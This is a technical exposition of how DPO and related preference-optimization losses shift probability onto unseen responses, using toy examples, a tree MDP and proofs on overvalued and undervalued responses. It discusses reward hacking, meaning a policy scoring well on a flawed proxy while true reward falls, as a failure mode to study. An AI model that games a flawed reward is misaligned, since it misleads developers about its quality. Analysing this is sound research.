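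For example, suppose the vocabulary is "tea", "coffee", "is", "was", "good" and "bad", and every text has three words. In the training pair, "tea is good" is the chosen response and "tea is bad" is the rejected one. Both contain "tea" and "is", so the logits of those words stay the same, while the logit of "good" rises by τ and that of "bad" falls by τ. The last column shows what happens if the rejected response is "coffee was bad" instead.

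| τ | "tea is good" | "tea is bad" | "good good good" | "tea is good", preferred to "coffee was bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.76% | 0.10% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 0.009% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.03% | Below 0.001% | 81% | 3.7% |

With the similar pair, the policy ends up writing "good good good", a response absent from the preference data. The loss still goes to zero, because the probability of "tea is bad" shrinks toward zero faster than that of "tea is good". With the dissimilar pair, the probabilities of all three words in the preferred response rise together, and the probability of the whole response grows toward 1 in 27. Every other three-word sequence made from those words, including those with repeats, approaches the same probability.

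Fisch and colleagues prove that probability generally moves from the preferred response to texts that repeat the word with the largest Δ, and that this happens faster when the two responses are similar. Their proof that the preferred response declines shows only that an upper bound on its probability falls at every step. That bound starts at 1, so the probability can rise first, as it does here until τ is about 1. A language model also uses context, so it can learn that "good" rarely follows "good".

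### Where the probability goes

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) object in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that accounts of training dynamics overlook the loss itself. DPO's gradient depends on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Once that gap reaches 5, the gradient's weight is below 1% of its maximum, however unlikely both responses have become. If both lost probability early in training, the loss then does almost nothing to restore it.

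Guo and colleagues also suggest why the drift tends to be downward. After pretraining and fine-tuning, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so parameter changes that damage what the model has learned tend to lower both probabilities. This adds to the other explanations. Nothing reverses the fall because the loss is the same with or without it, while the network and the data determine how large the fall is and which responses benefit.

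The accounts differ in how much they predict about the responses that gain:

| Account | When the preferred response falls | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular policy, one pair | Never | All absent responses change by the same factor |
| Razin and colleagues, single tokens | When the two unembeddings are similar, or likely tokens align with W_w − W_l | Tokens whose unembeddings align with W_w − W_l |
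| Razin and colleagues, long responses | When the CHES score is high | No general prediction |
| Ren and Sutherland | When the push on the rejected response dominates | The response that was already most likely |
| Small edit distance | When the texts share most tokens | Tokens that are likelier after the mistake, by the calculation above |
| Fisch and colleagues, bag of words | When the texts share most words | Texts that repeat the most distinctive word |
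| Guo and colleagues | When training damages what the model learned earlier | No specific prediction |

The one-token experiments can distinguish between two of these accounts. Before DPO, OLMo-1B gave "No" an average probability of 0.85, making it the most likely alternative to the rejected "Never". During DPO, the probability of "No" fell as low as 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose. This fits the account based on unembeddings, whereas squeezing alone would have made "No" even more likely. Squeezing is more plausible when the preferred response is itself unlikely, as in the training that Ren and Sutherland studied, where DPO lowered the probability of every response they tracked.

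Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how fast any text gains or loses probability when responses are full-length. The rate depends on how the text's hidden embeddings align with those of the two training responses, but the signs of the coefficients vary with the model's predictions at each token. They found no simple description of which texts gain, and left the question open. The refusal experiment avoids this problem because a judge model can classify every response as a refusal or compliance, even though no theory predicted which texts the model would write.

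## What happened in the toy tree experiment?

A real language model can produce too many possible texts to check which ones gain probability during DPO training. Rafailov and colleagues therefore built a miniature version of text generation with few enough possible responses to track the probability of each one. They wanted to show that DPO-style losses move probability to responses absent from the preference data in general, not only in large language models.

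### A tree with 27 trajectories

The toy tree is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual way to describe a series of choices in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, a distribution over starting states and a rule for which state comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*From r to Q* describes text generation as a series of actions, where each action is the choice of the next token, which is then appended to the text. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and generation stops at a special end token. Because appending involves no chance and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, the states form a tree that starts at the prompt.

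The tree in the experiment has one starting state, s₁, which represents the prompt. In every state the policy chooses among three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂, as if the vocabulary had three tokens. The first choice leads to s₂, s₃ or s₄, and the second leads to one of nine leaves, s₅ to s₁₃. At the leaf the policy makes a third choice, but all three actions lead to the same final state, s∞. A complete path, called a trajectory, represents a complete response.

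Three choices with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 trajectories. These follow only nine routes through the states, because the third action doesn't change where the path goes. Rafailov and colleagues still count trajectories that differ only in the third action as separate, just as two texts that differ only in the last word are separate responses.

The tree structure doesn't rule out any of the equal-loss policies. A policy has two free probabilities in each of the 13 states where it chooses an action. That makes 26 in total, the number needed to specify any distribution over 27 trajectories.

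### Three demonstrations and one preference

Training had the usual two stages. The policy first learned to imitate three demonstrations and then trained on a single preference between two of them.

| Trajectory | Demonstration? | Role in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ → s₃, a₁ → s₉, a₀ → s∞ | Yes | Preferred |
| s₁, a₀ → s₂, a₀ → s₅, a₀ → s∞ | Yes | Rejected |
| s₁, a₂ → s₄, a₂ → s₁₃, a₂ → s∞ | Yes | Absent |
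| The other 24 | No | Absent |

The policy was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. Rafailov and colleagues trained it with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. One comparison fixes at most one of the 26 dimensions, so each loss leaves at least 25 free.

IPO and the hinge loss both have a target log-ratio gap of 1/β, so the target differs greatly across the three values of β. At β = 0.5, the odds of the preferred trajectory against the rejected one must rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and at β = 0.01 it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

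The paper's main text says that the supervised stage used preferred responses, but its appendix lists all three demonstrations. This discrepancy affects how to interpret a fall in the preferred trajectory's probability. If the policy had imitated only that trajectory, it would already produce it almost every time, leaving the probability almost no room to rise. If it had trained equally on all three demonstrations, the probability would start near one third and have plenty of room to rise.

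The other inconsistency is in the legend of the DPO plot for β = 0.01, which labels the trajectory through s₂ and s₅ as chosen, although it is the rejected one in the text. The general finding that probability moves from the pair to other trajectories doesn't depend on which label is right, but any claim about the preferred trajectory alone depends on it.

### Where the probability went

With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to trajectories outside the preference data and became concentrated on a few of them. Both trajectories in the preference pair, including the preferred one, lost probability during training. Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends at every β. They plot these results over the course of training and don't give final percentages.

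The curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the policy seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the preferred trajectory, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated the experiment three more times. The repetitions differed in how much probability went to trajectories absent from the preference data. They take this variation as a sign that the DPO loss has many solutions.

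That reading is reasonable, but the variation could have other causes. If the network's initial weights differed between runs, the supervised stage could have produced a different reference policy each time. The runs may also have stopped at different values of the loss, since DPO has no finite minimum with one label. The algebra of the comparison graph already proves that many solutions exist, so the repeated runs mainly show that training doesn't reliably reach the same one.

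To help locate the cause of the decline, we can consider a policy with a separate logit for every action in every state, instead of an RNN's shared weights. The preferred and rejected trajectories share only s₁, where a DPO step would raise the logit of a₁ and lower that of a₀ by the same amount. At s₃ and s₉, the step would only push toward the preferred trajectory's actions. All three of the preferred trajectory's action probabilities would therefore rise at every step, and so would their product.

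For illustration, suppose the supervised stage gives each first action a probability of ⅓ and each demonstrated later action a probability of 0.9. The shift in the first column is the increase in the logit of a₁ at s₁.

| Logit shift at s₁ | Preferred | Rejected | Third demonstration | Other 24 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 19% |
| 1 | 55% | 7% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 86% | 0.02% | 1% | 13% |

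This policy behaves as a developer would hope, even though its loss leaves just as many dimensions unconstrained. This suggests that the RNN's shared weights cause the decline under DPO.

An extreme form of sharing gives the opposite result. Suppose the policy has a single logit per action, shared across all states, like the bag-of-words policy that Fisch and colleagues analyze. The preferred trajectory contains a₁ twice and a₀ once, while the rejected one contains a₀ three times. Training on this pair therefore makes a₁ more likely and a₀ less likely in every state, even though the preferred trajectory ends with a₀.

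If this policy starts from the frequencies in the three demonstrations, the preferred trajectory has a probability of 2.2%. That rises to 4.5% after a logit shift of 1 and falls to 0.06% after a shift of 4. At that point, the policy chooses a₁ three times in a row 92% of the time, although that trajectory appears in no demonstration or comparison. The RNN could distinguish between states, so this policy exaggerates how closely the RNN's actions were linked. But the example shows how a single preference can concentrate probability on one absent trajectory while the loss keeps falling.

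### Did the policy get worse?

Rafailov and colleagues describe the losses as "extrapolating incorrectly", but the experiment can't show that. They don't specify a reward for any trajectory, so the only information about quality is that one trajectory is better than another. The 25 absent trajectories could all be worse than the rejected one or all better than the preferred one.

In the calculation with one logit per action, the trajectory that becomes most likely passes through s₃ and s₉, as the preferred one does, and differs only in its last action, which has no effect in this tree. If reward depended only on the states visited, the two would be equally good. A move toward the third demonstration might be harmless too, since developers normally choose demonstrations worth imitating. The paper's captions separate the trajectories in the preference pair from those "out of distribution",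 but they don't make clear which group includes the third demonstration.

Rafailov and colleagues say that reaching the best policy may require a small amount of extrapolation, but that too much is potentially harmful. Without a reward, we can't tell where in the tree extrapolation becomes harmful.

They also say that some decline in the probability of preferred responses is expected, citing an argument from *From r to Q*. If the reference policy closely imitates the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), which can only fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference. A policy that already produces the preferred responses as often as they occur in the data can't make all of them more likely. This argument doesn't explain a fall here if the supervised stage used all three demonstrations, because the preferred trajectory's probability could then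 roughly triple.

The paper contrasts these losses with standard RLHF, where errors in the reward determine the policy less directly, but it reports no RLHF run on the tree. The toy test by Xu and colleagues is stronger because every prompt had a known best response and they also trained PPO on the same pairs. The tree experiment adds evidence that probability moves in a similar way when the policy builds a response through several choices, and that this happens with IPO and SLiC as well as DPO.

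It is hard to say how closely the tree resembles language model training. Rafailov and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerated the scarcity of data by using a single preference, but argue that the example is still relevant because preference datasets are small compared with the models they train. The tree's one pair includes 7% of all possible responses, a larger share than a language model's preference data would cover, but every update comes from that pair. A language model also trains on thousands of other prompts, and some of those updates may counteract the drift caused by one pair.

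### Implicit bootstrapping

In a separate appendix, Rafailov and colleagues suggest another reason DPO-style training might go wrong on absent responses. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. Many such methods use bootstrapping, which means estimating an action's value partly from the estimated values of later actions. If some later actions never appear in the data, their estimates can be badly wrong, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

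The suggestion relies on the token-level derivation in *From r to Q*. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with the KL penalty included. Let V(s) be the corresponding value of the state, and let s′ be the state that follows. The optimal policy then satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′),

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β),

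π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β),

where V is zero once the response has ended. The last equation has the same form as a language model's softmax. *From r to Q* concludes that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, with its logits, multiplied by β, as the Q-values.

The sum in V(s) includes every token in the vocabulary, even those that never follow s in the data. An inflated Q-value for one unseen token therefore raises V(s), which raises the Q-value of the token that led to s. Rafailov and colleagues call this implicit bootstrapping, because DPO never computes these values explicitly. They predict that it gets worse as β shrinks, because V(s) then approaches the highest Q-value of any single next token.

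For example, suppose all three actions in a state are worth 0, but the model overvalues one of them by 1, and the reference policy chooses that action 10% of the time. The state's estimated value is about 0.25 at β = 0.5, 0.77 at β = 0.1, and 0.98 at β = 0.01, where almost the entire error reaches the previous step.

This may not be a separate cause. Ordinary offline Q-learning repeatedly updates its estimates toward targets that contain the values of unseen actions, so errors spread through training. The DPO loss contains no such targets. It uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the two responses, and unseen tokens affect those only because the probabilities at each step must sum to one.

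The size of the bootstrapping term also depends on which token-level reward we attribute to the model. *From r to Q* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, because they have the same optimal policy. One reward that fits any DPO-trained policy is the token's own implicit reward, β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. Putting it into the equations gives V(s) = β log Σ_a π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0 in every state. With this reward, no value passes back from unseen tokens, although the policy and the loss are the same. The equations alone therefore don't show that implicit bootstrapping makes DPO fail, though it may still be a useful way to think about how token choices depend on each other.

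The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Rafailov and colleagues note that it would explain why, in their summarization experiments, policies whose implicit rewards fitted the preferences well didn't necessarily write better summaries. Other explanations fit that result equally well, including that the loss doesn't directly constrain the implicit rewards of absent responses. Those experiments also showed more overoptimization at small β, as the hypothesis predicts, but that could be because a small β lets the policy move further from the reference. In the example above, varying β over the values used in the tree experiment changed the state's value from 0.25 to 0.98. For the tree itself, however, Rafailov and colleagues report consistent trends and don't describe a stronger effect at β = 0.01. They didn't measure the Q-values of unseen actions in the tree, which would have been a more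 direct test.

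## When does a rarely sampled poor response get overvalued?

The toy tree had no rewards, so it couldn't show whether the responses that gained probability were bad ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyzes small examples in which every response has a known true reward. It calls two errors reward hacking, a general term for doing well on a flawed measure while doing badly on the real one. In Type I, a poor response looks better than it is, and the trained policy produces it too often. Type II is the opposite error, in which a good response looks worse than it is and the policy produces it too rarely.

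Rashidinejad and Tian separate the two because preference training involves two mismatches. Offline reinforcement learning usually starts from a dataset alone, so the only mismatch is between the data and the learned policy. Preference training also starts from a reference policy that may already be good, and the data often come from another model, so the reference policy can also be mismatched with the data. Training can then make the model worse at something the reference policy did well.

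### Four cases

Both definitions concern poorly covered responses, but the same errors can also affect absent ones, for a different reason.

| Response | Coverage | How the error arises | Does it need a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, overvalued | Absent | Shared parameters or an arbitrary choice among equal-loss policies raise its probability | No |
| Poor, overvalued | Poorly covered | It wins its few comparisons by luck | Yes |
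| Good, undervalued | Absent | No label raises its probability, and it loses some as other responses gain | No |
| Good, undervalued | Poorly covered | It loses its few comparisons by bad luck | Yes |

Huang and colleagues' example with one safe and two rare responses involves no label noise. Yet when the data contain neither rare response, DPO can put 94% of the probability on the bad one, and the safe response then falls from 50% to about 6%. Huang and colleagues note that every response in the data becomes less likely here, as researchers have observed in real DPO training.

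### How one label can mislead

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true reward is 1 lower than its opponent's still wins 27% of comparisons. If its reward is 3 lower, it wins about 5%. A policy that followed a single label would therefore lose 0.27 units of reward on average in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The average loss is largest for moderately poor responses, at a gap of about 1.3, because raters rarely prefer a terrible response by accident and preferring a slightly worse one loses little reward.

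*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one wrong label can outweigh a large amount of good data. Response y₁ has a true reward of 1, while y₂ and y₃ have rewards of 0. Raters compare y₁ with y₂ a thousand times and y₁ with y₃ once. The thousand labels give a good estimate of the gap between y₁ and y₂. But the single label on y₃ has a 27% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the best-fitting reward for y₃ is infinitely higher than the one for y₁.

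The thousand labels can't correct this because they constrain only the gap between y₁ and y₂. The single comparison is the only evidence about how much probability y₃ should have relative to the other two. Without it, y₃ would be a separate component of the comparison graph, and the loss would not constrain its probability. Zhu and colleagues analyze this problem in an explicit reward model, so fitting one does not by itself avoid it.

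This error can arise without shared parameters, unlike the overvaluation of an absent response. A tabular policy reaches it by ordinary gradient descent, but not on the first step. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all rewards start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset ranks responses by their wins minus their losses. Here y₁ would have about 730 wins and 270 losses, while y₃ has one win, so y₁ ranks far above y₃ after that step.

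The order changes with repeated passes over the data. Suppose we train a tabular policy with DPO at β = 1, starting from equal probabilities and taking a step of size 0.1 for each label. During the first pass, the gap between the logits of y₁ and y₂ settles near its correct value of 1. The wrong label raises the logit of y₃ by only about 0.06 per pass, but no other label lowers it. After about six passes, y₃ overtakes y₁. Zhu and colleagues use their one-step result to explain why one or two passes can produce good reward models, although the models get worse after that.

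### Three responses and one lucky win

Rashidinejad and Tian prove in Proposition 1 that failure is guaranteed in an example of this kind. The example again has three responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best response, y₁, has a reward of 1, and y₃ has a reward of 0. Each of the N pairs in the dataset compares y₁ to y₂ with probability 1 − 1/N, or to y₃ with probability 1/N.

The policy is a softmax whose logits must lie between 0 and 1, so no response can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely as another. The "best-in-class" policy has the highest average true reward under this restriction. According to the proposition, for some problems of this kind, the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best-in-class policy's with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)).

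That probability is the product of two chances:

- **The data compare y₃ exactly once.** Any of the N pairs could be the one that contains it, so the chance is N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). This is 0.5 for N = 2 and falls toward 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows.
- **The label is wrong.** With a reward gap of 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269.

The product is about 0.099, so the failure occurs in roughly one dataset in ten. The exact chance is a little higher, about 11% for large N, because y₃ can also appear in two or more comparisons and win them all by luck. In another 37% of datasets, y₃ is an absent response, so it doesn't appear in the DPO loss.

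The proof uses two versions of the problem. In the "uniform start", y₂ has a reward of 0 and the reference policy makes all three responses equally likely. In the "best start", y₂ has a reward of 1 and the reference policy is already the best in its class. To simplify the algebra, Rashidinejad and Tian let an oracle reveal the best logits for y₁ and y₂, which leaves DPO only the logit of y₃ to choose. Call this logit θ₃ and its starting value θ₃⁰. The only part of the loss that depends on θ₃ comes from the wrong label and is proportional to

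−log σ(β(θ₃ − θ₃⁰)).

This falls as θ₃ rises, so for any positive β, DPO sets θ₃ to its maximum of 1.

| Version | Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Uniform start | Best in class | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Uniform start | DPO after the wrong label | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Best start | Reference and best in class | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.845 |
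| Best start | DPO after the wrong label | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

In the uniform start, the shortfall is e/(e + 2) − e/(2e + 1), or about 0.154, the source of the proposition's 0.15. In the best start, it is 2e/(2e + 1) − 2/3, or about 0.178.

In the uniform start, the trained policy is still better than the reference policy, and the wrong label only prevents part of the possible improvement. In the best start, training makes a good policy worse and more than doubles the probability of the bad response. In both versions, y₃ becomes only as likely as y₁, because both logits are at the upper limit.

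The oracle makes the problem easier for DPO. Because y₃ appears in the loss only once, as the winner, DPO sets its logit to 1 with or without the oracle, and no choice of the other two logits gives a higher average reward than the table shows. The result can be much worse from the best start. If the labels on y₁ and y₂ split evenly, the loss is lowest when both their logits fall to 0. The policy then produces y₃ 58% of the time, and its average reward is 0.42.

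The limit on the logits also makes the failure less severe. Without it, y₃ would be the only undefeated response once y₁ and y₂ had each won at least one comparison against the other. DPO would then push the probability of y₃ toward 1 and the average reward toward 0. Zhu and colleagues find that their version, which has no such limit, loses the whole reward gap, with a failure probability of at least 0.09.

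Rashidinejad and Tian argue that their result is stronger than earlier proofs that DPO can fail. They object that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rely on unbounded rewards, and that the failure in *The Importance of Online Data* depends on events whose probability approaches zero. They also object that the policy in Huang and colleagues' example changes the probability of unsampled responses, which they say gradient-based training would not do. That last objection holds for a tabular policy, but a neural network can change those probabilities through shared parameters.

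Rashidinejad and Tian's result avoids all three weaknesses. A failure probability of 10% doesn't vanish as the dataset grows, and gradient descent would raise the logit of y₃ in the best start. But they overstate the similarity when they call the setting close to practice. Language models don't confine their logits to such a narrow range, and preference datasets rarely compare the same two responses hundreds of times.

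### Why staying close to the reference policy doesn't help

The proposition covers DPO, IPO, SimPO (a DPO variant without a reference policy) and χPO, which Huang and colleagues designed with a chi-squared penalty to prevent overoptimization. DPO and SimPO fail in both versions for every setting of their parameters. The proof establishes failure for IPO only in the uniform start and for χPO only in the best start, for β up to 1/3.

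In the uniform start, the reference policy already produces the bad response a third of the time, so staying close to it means continuing to produce that response. The trained policy's reverse KL divergence from the reference is about 0.08 nats and the best policy's is about 0.12, so a KL penalty would favour the trained policy even though it is worse.

With the best starting policy, training would ideally leave the policy unchanged. But with a single unanimous label, DPO widens the gap as far as the policy class allows, for any β. The final divergence is still only about 0.10 nats, so a developer monitoring it would see nothing unusual.

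IPO does better in the best start when its parameter τ is large, because its target gap is 1/(2τ), or 1/β with β = 2τ. With the oracle's help and τ = 10, the wrong label raises the logit of y₃ by only 0.05 and lowers average reward by about 0.007. In the uniform start, the wrong label trains the model to make y₃ more likely than y₁ for every τ, so IPO always leaves y₃ at the upper limit.

χPO's loss contains the probability ratios π/π_ref as well as their logarithms, so the logit of y₃ can affect its loss on pairs that don't include y₃. In the best start, y₁ and y₂ have equal probabilities and their ratios cancel, so only the wrong label influences θ₃. For β up to 1/3, the clipping in χPO's loss never takes effect, and the loss falls until θ₃ reaches 1. In the uniform start, by contrast, we can check that χPO finds the best policy if it has the oracle's help, β is at most 1/3, and y₁ wins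 about 73% of a large number of comparisons with y₂. Raising y₃ would shrink the difference between the ratios of y₁ and y₂, which those labels push to be larger.

χPO comes with a proof that it does nearly as well as any policy the reference policy covers well, so its failure in the best start looks like a contradiction. Rashidinejad and Tian explain that it isn't one, because the proof assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. In the best start, the reference policy produces y₃ 16% of the time. If it had generated the data, about 26% of the pairs would have compared y₃ with one of the other two responses. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would then contain about 260 such comparisons instead of one, and a single wrong label would hardly matter.

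The assumption matters because χPO measures distance from the reference policy, while the uncertainty depends on the data. If y₃ appears once in 1,000 pairs, it makes up one in 2,000 of the responses in the dataset. The trained policy in the best start produces y₃ at 667 times that rate, but at only 2.1 times the reference policy's rate. Rashidinejad and Tian consider the assumption too restrictive because developers often reuse preference data from other models. The proposition is less of a concern for developers who sample their own pairs.

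### Does more data solve the problem?

The proposition holds for every N of at least 2, but the problem changes with N. Each pair has a 1/N chance of comparing y₃, so a dataset of N pairs contains one such comparison on average, however large N is. The proposition therefore doesn't show that more data never helps on a fixed problem.

The failure would disappear as the dataset grew if the chance of sampling the comparison stayed fixed. Suppose 1% of pairs compared y₁ with y₃. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about 100 such comparisons, and the chance of y₃ winning at least half of 100 is below one in 100,000. Zhu and colleagues state more generally that, for a fixed distribution of pairs, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones as the number of samples grows, provided the pairs connect all the responses.

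They defend the changing example as a model of problems where the number of samples is comparable to the number of quantities to estimate. That describes text well, because a larger dataset also brings in new responses that appear only once. As the number of rare responses grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one poor response will be overvalued. If each has a 10% chance of winning its only comparison by luck, the chance that at least one wins is 65% for ten responses and over 99% for fifty.

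In ordinary preference data, most prompts have one pair with one label, so both responses are poorly covered. A wrong label then reverses the ranking of that pair, rather than outweighing many labels on better responses. Whether other prompts correct the mistake depends on how the network relates their responses to the ones in this pair.

### Pessimism

The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, the principle behind χPO's chi-squared penalty. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* with a learner that observes rewards directly instead of comparisons. The best response always earns 0.5. The others earn 0 or 1, averaging 0.25. If the learner tries one of the others just once and gets a 1, that response has the highest observed average, so a learner that chooses by observed average picks it.

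A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average probably exceeds. For a response with n samples, the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use is

√(log(2K/δ) / (2n)),

where K is the number of responses and δ sets the confidence level. A response with no samples gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. Here are the values for two responses and δ = 0.05, with a third row showing what an absent response would get:

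| Response | Samples | Observed average | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1.00 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The learner now picks the best response. The lucky response would need eight rewards of 1 in a row to overtake it, and the chance of that is about one in 65,000.

Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a learner that takes its estimates at face value needs enough samples of every response, since any of them could look good by chance. A pessimistic learner can compete with any policy whose choices are well covered, even if the data include few or no samples of other responses. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its average shortfall from the best response shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where N is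 the number of samples and the best response makes up at least a fraction 1/C of them.

Comparisons need a different penalty, because they give information only about differences in reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao developed one in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). In the tabular version, the penalty is computed from a matrix L that represents the comparison graph. The diagonal entry for a response is the share of comparisons that include it, and the off-diagonal entry for two responses is minus the share that compare them. The penalty for response j is the length of column j of (L + εI)^(−1/2), divided by √n, where n is the number of comparisons, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. A response with no comparisons gets the largest possible penalty, 1/√(εn).

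*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* also gives an example where raters compare one pair n − 1 times and another pair once. Choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses more than 0.1 on average, while the pessimistic version's loss goes to zero as n grows.

That guarantee requires bounded rewards. If a poor response wins its only comparison and rewards are unbounded, its best-fitting reward is infinite, so subtracting a finite penalty makes no difference. Zhu and colleagues saw the pessimistic version fail in a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 responses, and suggested unbounded rewards as the likely reason, though they ran only one random seed. They add that confidence bounds for a neural network are hard to calculate and take a lot of computation, which is why ordinary language model training doesn't use this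 form of pessimism.

Pessimism has a further drawback even when the bounds are exact. The penalty depends only on how often a response appears, so an excellent response with one comparison is penalized as much as an equally rare poor one. Rashidinejad and Tian note that the usual guarantees ensure only that the learner matches the best policy the data cover. If the reference policy already favours a good response that the data barely include, a pessimistic learner can satisfy those guarantees and still produce a worse policy than the reference.

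## When does a good response get undervalued?

A pessimistic learner can reject a good response because it rarely appears in the data. DPO can do the same after a single unlucky label, even if the model initially favoured that response.

### One undeserved loss

Proposition 2 in Rashidinejad and Tian reverses the roles in their earlier three-response example. The best response is now y₃, with a true reward of 1, while y₁ and y₂ have a reward of 0. The reference policy has logits of 0, 0 and 1. Logits must again lie between 0 and 1, so no policy in the class is better than the reference policy. As before, a dataset of N pairs contains, on average, one comparison of y₃ with y₁.

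The chance that y₃ appears in exactly one comparison and is wrongly labeled the loser is again at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%. When this happens, training lowers the average true reward by more than 0.1, according to the proposition.

The proof in the appendix again lets an oracle reveal the best logits for y₁ and y₂, both 0, which leaves only y₃'s logit θ₃ to choose. The unlucky label contributes a loss proportional to

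−log σ(β(1 − θ₃)).

This falls as θ₃ falls, so for any positive β, DPO moves θ₃ from 1 to 0 and makes all three responses equally likely.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (best in class) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
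| DPO without the oracle | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.155 |

DPO and SimPO lose 0.243 here, as does χPO for β up to 1. The proposition's smaller figure of 0.1 comes from IPO, which stops at its target gap of 1/(2τ) and loses 0.124 at τ = 1. A larger τ reduces the damage further, but it also reduces how much IPO learns from correct labels.

The last row assumes that the labels on y₁ and y₂ split evenly. The loss is then lowest when both their logits rise to 1, which widens their gap to y₃ but keeps them equal to each other. If the logits had no limits, DPO would push the probability of y₃, and with it the average reward, toward zero.

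The probability of y₃ falls gradually, however. Suppose β = 1, each label updates the logits with a step size of 0.1, and the other labels keep y₁ and y₂ equally likely. Without limits on the logits, the probability falls from 58% to 56% after one pass over the data, 42% after ten, and 9% after a hundred.

A language model may answer some prompts well and others badly, and one training run changes its behaviour on both. Training can therefore affect prompts where the policy is already the best available, even though a developer would have no reason to train on those prompts alone. On such prompts, a correct label can improve the policy only slightly, while a wrong one can make it much worse. In this example, a win for y₃ changes nothing, because its logit is already at the upper limit. As in the earlier example, the reverse KL divergence stays small, at about 0.12 nats after the DPO failure.

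### Why adding a supervised term backfires

Proposition 2 also covers DPO with a supervised term, which Proposition 1 doesn't list. This method adds a term, weighted by η, that rewards high log-probability on the preferred responses. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the total probability of the preferred responses lowers the total probability of the others.

That helps in the earlier example, where y₃ was a poor response that won one comparison by chance. Nearly every pair has y₁ or y₂ as its preferred response, so the supervised term pushes y₃ down in nearly all of them, while the wrong label pushes it up in only one. We can check that, with 1,000 pairs and the oracle's help, any η above about 0.005 recovers the best policy in both versions of that example.

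When y₃ is the good response and has lost its only comparison, it is never the preferred response. The supervised term and the unlucky label then push it in the same direction. (The published proof mistakenly counts y₃ as the preferred response in the pair it lost. Correcting this makes the downward push stronger, so the conclusion holds.)

The supervised term can cause the failure even without an unlucky label. With 1,000 pairs and η = 0.02, by the same calculation, y₃'s logit falls to 0 both when y₃ never appears in the data and when it wins its only comparison. The failure then occurs in nearly every dataset, instead of about one in ten. With plain DPO and the oracle, y₃ would keep its logit of 1 in both cases.

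### Why pessimism doesn't protect a good starting policy

Pessimistic methods are guaranteed only to match the best policy that the data cover. Here the data consist almost entirely of y₁ and y₂, which both have a value of 0. A policy that never produces y₃ therefore does as well as any well-covered policy, even though the reference policy had a value of 0.576.

For learners that observe rewards directly, the bound on the shortfall is √(C/N). Here y₃ makes up about one in 2N responses, so C, the inverse of that share, is about 2N and the bound is about √2, however large N is. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so the bound gives no useful information about y₃.

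The lower confidence bounds lead to the same result. With three responses and δ = 0.05, a single reward of 1 for y₃ gives a bound of 1 − 1.55 = −0.55, while a thousand rewards of 0 for y₁ give a bound of −0.05. The pessimistic learner therefore prefers y₁, even though y₃ has the higher average observed reward.

Rashidinejad and Tian find the same weakness in POWER, their own pessimistic method. POWER trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, and its final loss also contains a supervised term. They prove that POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example if η is large enough, but that it loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example for every η.

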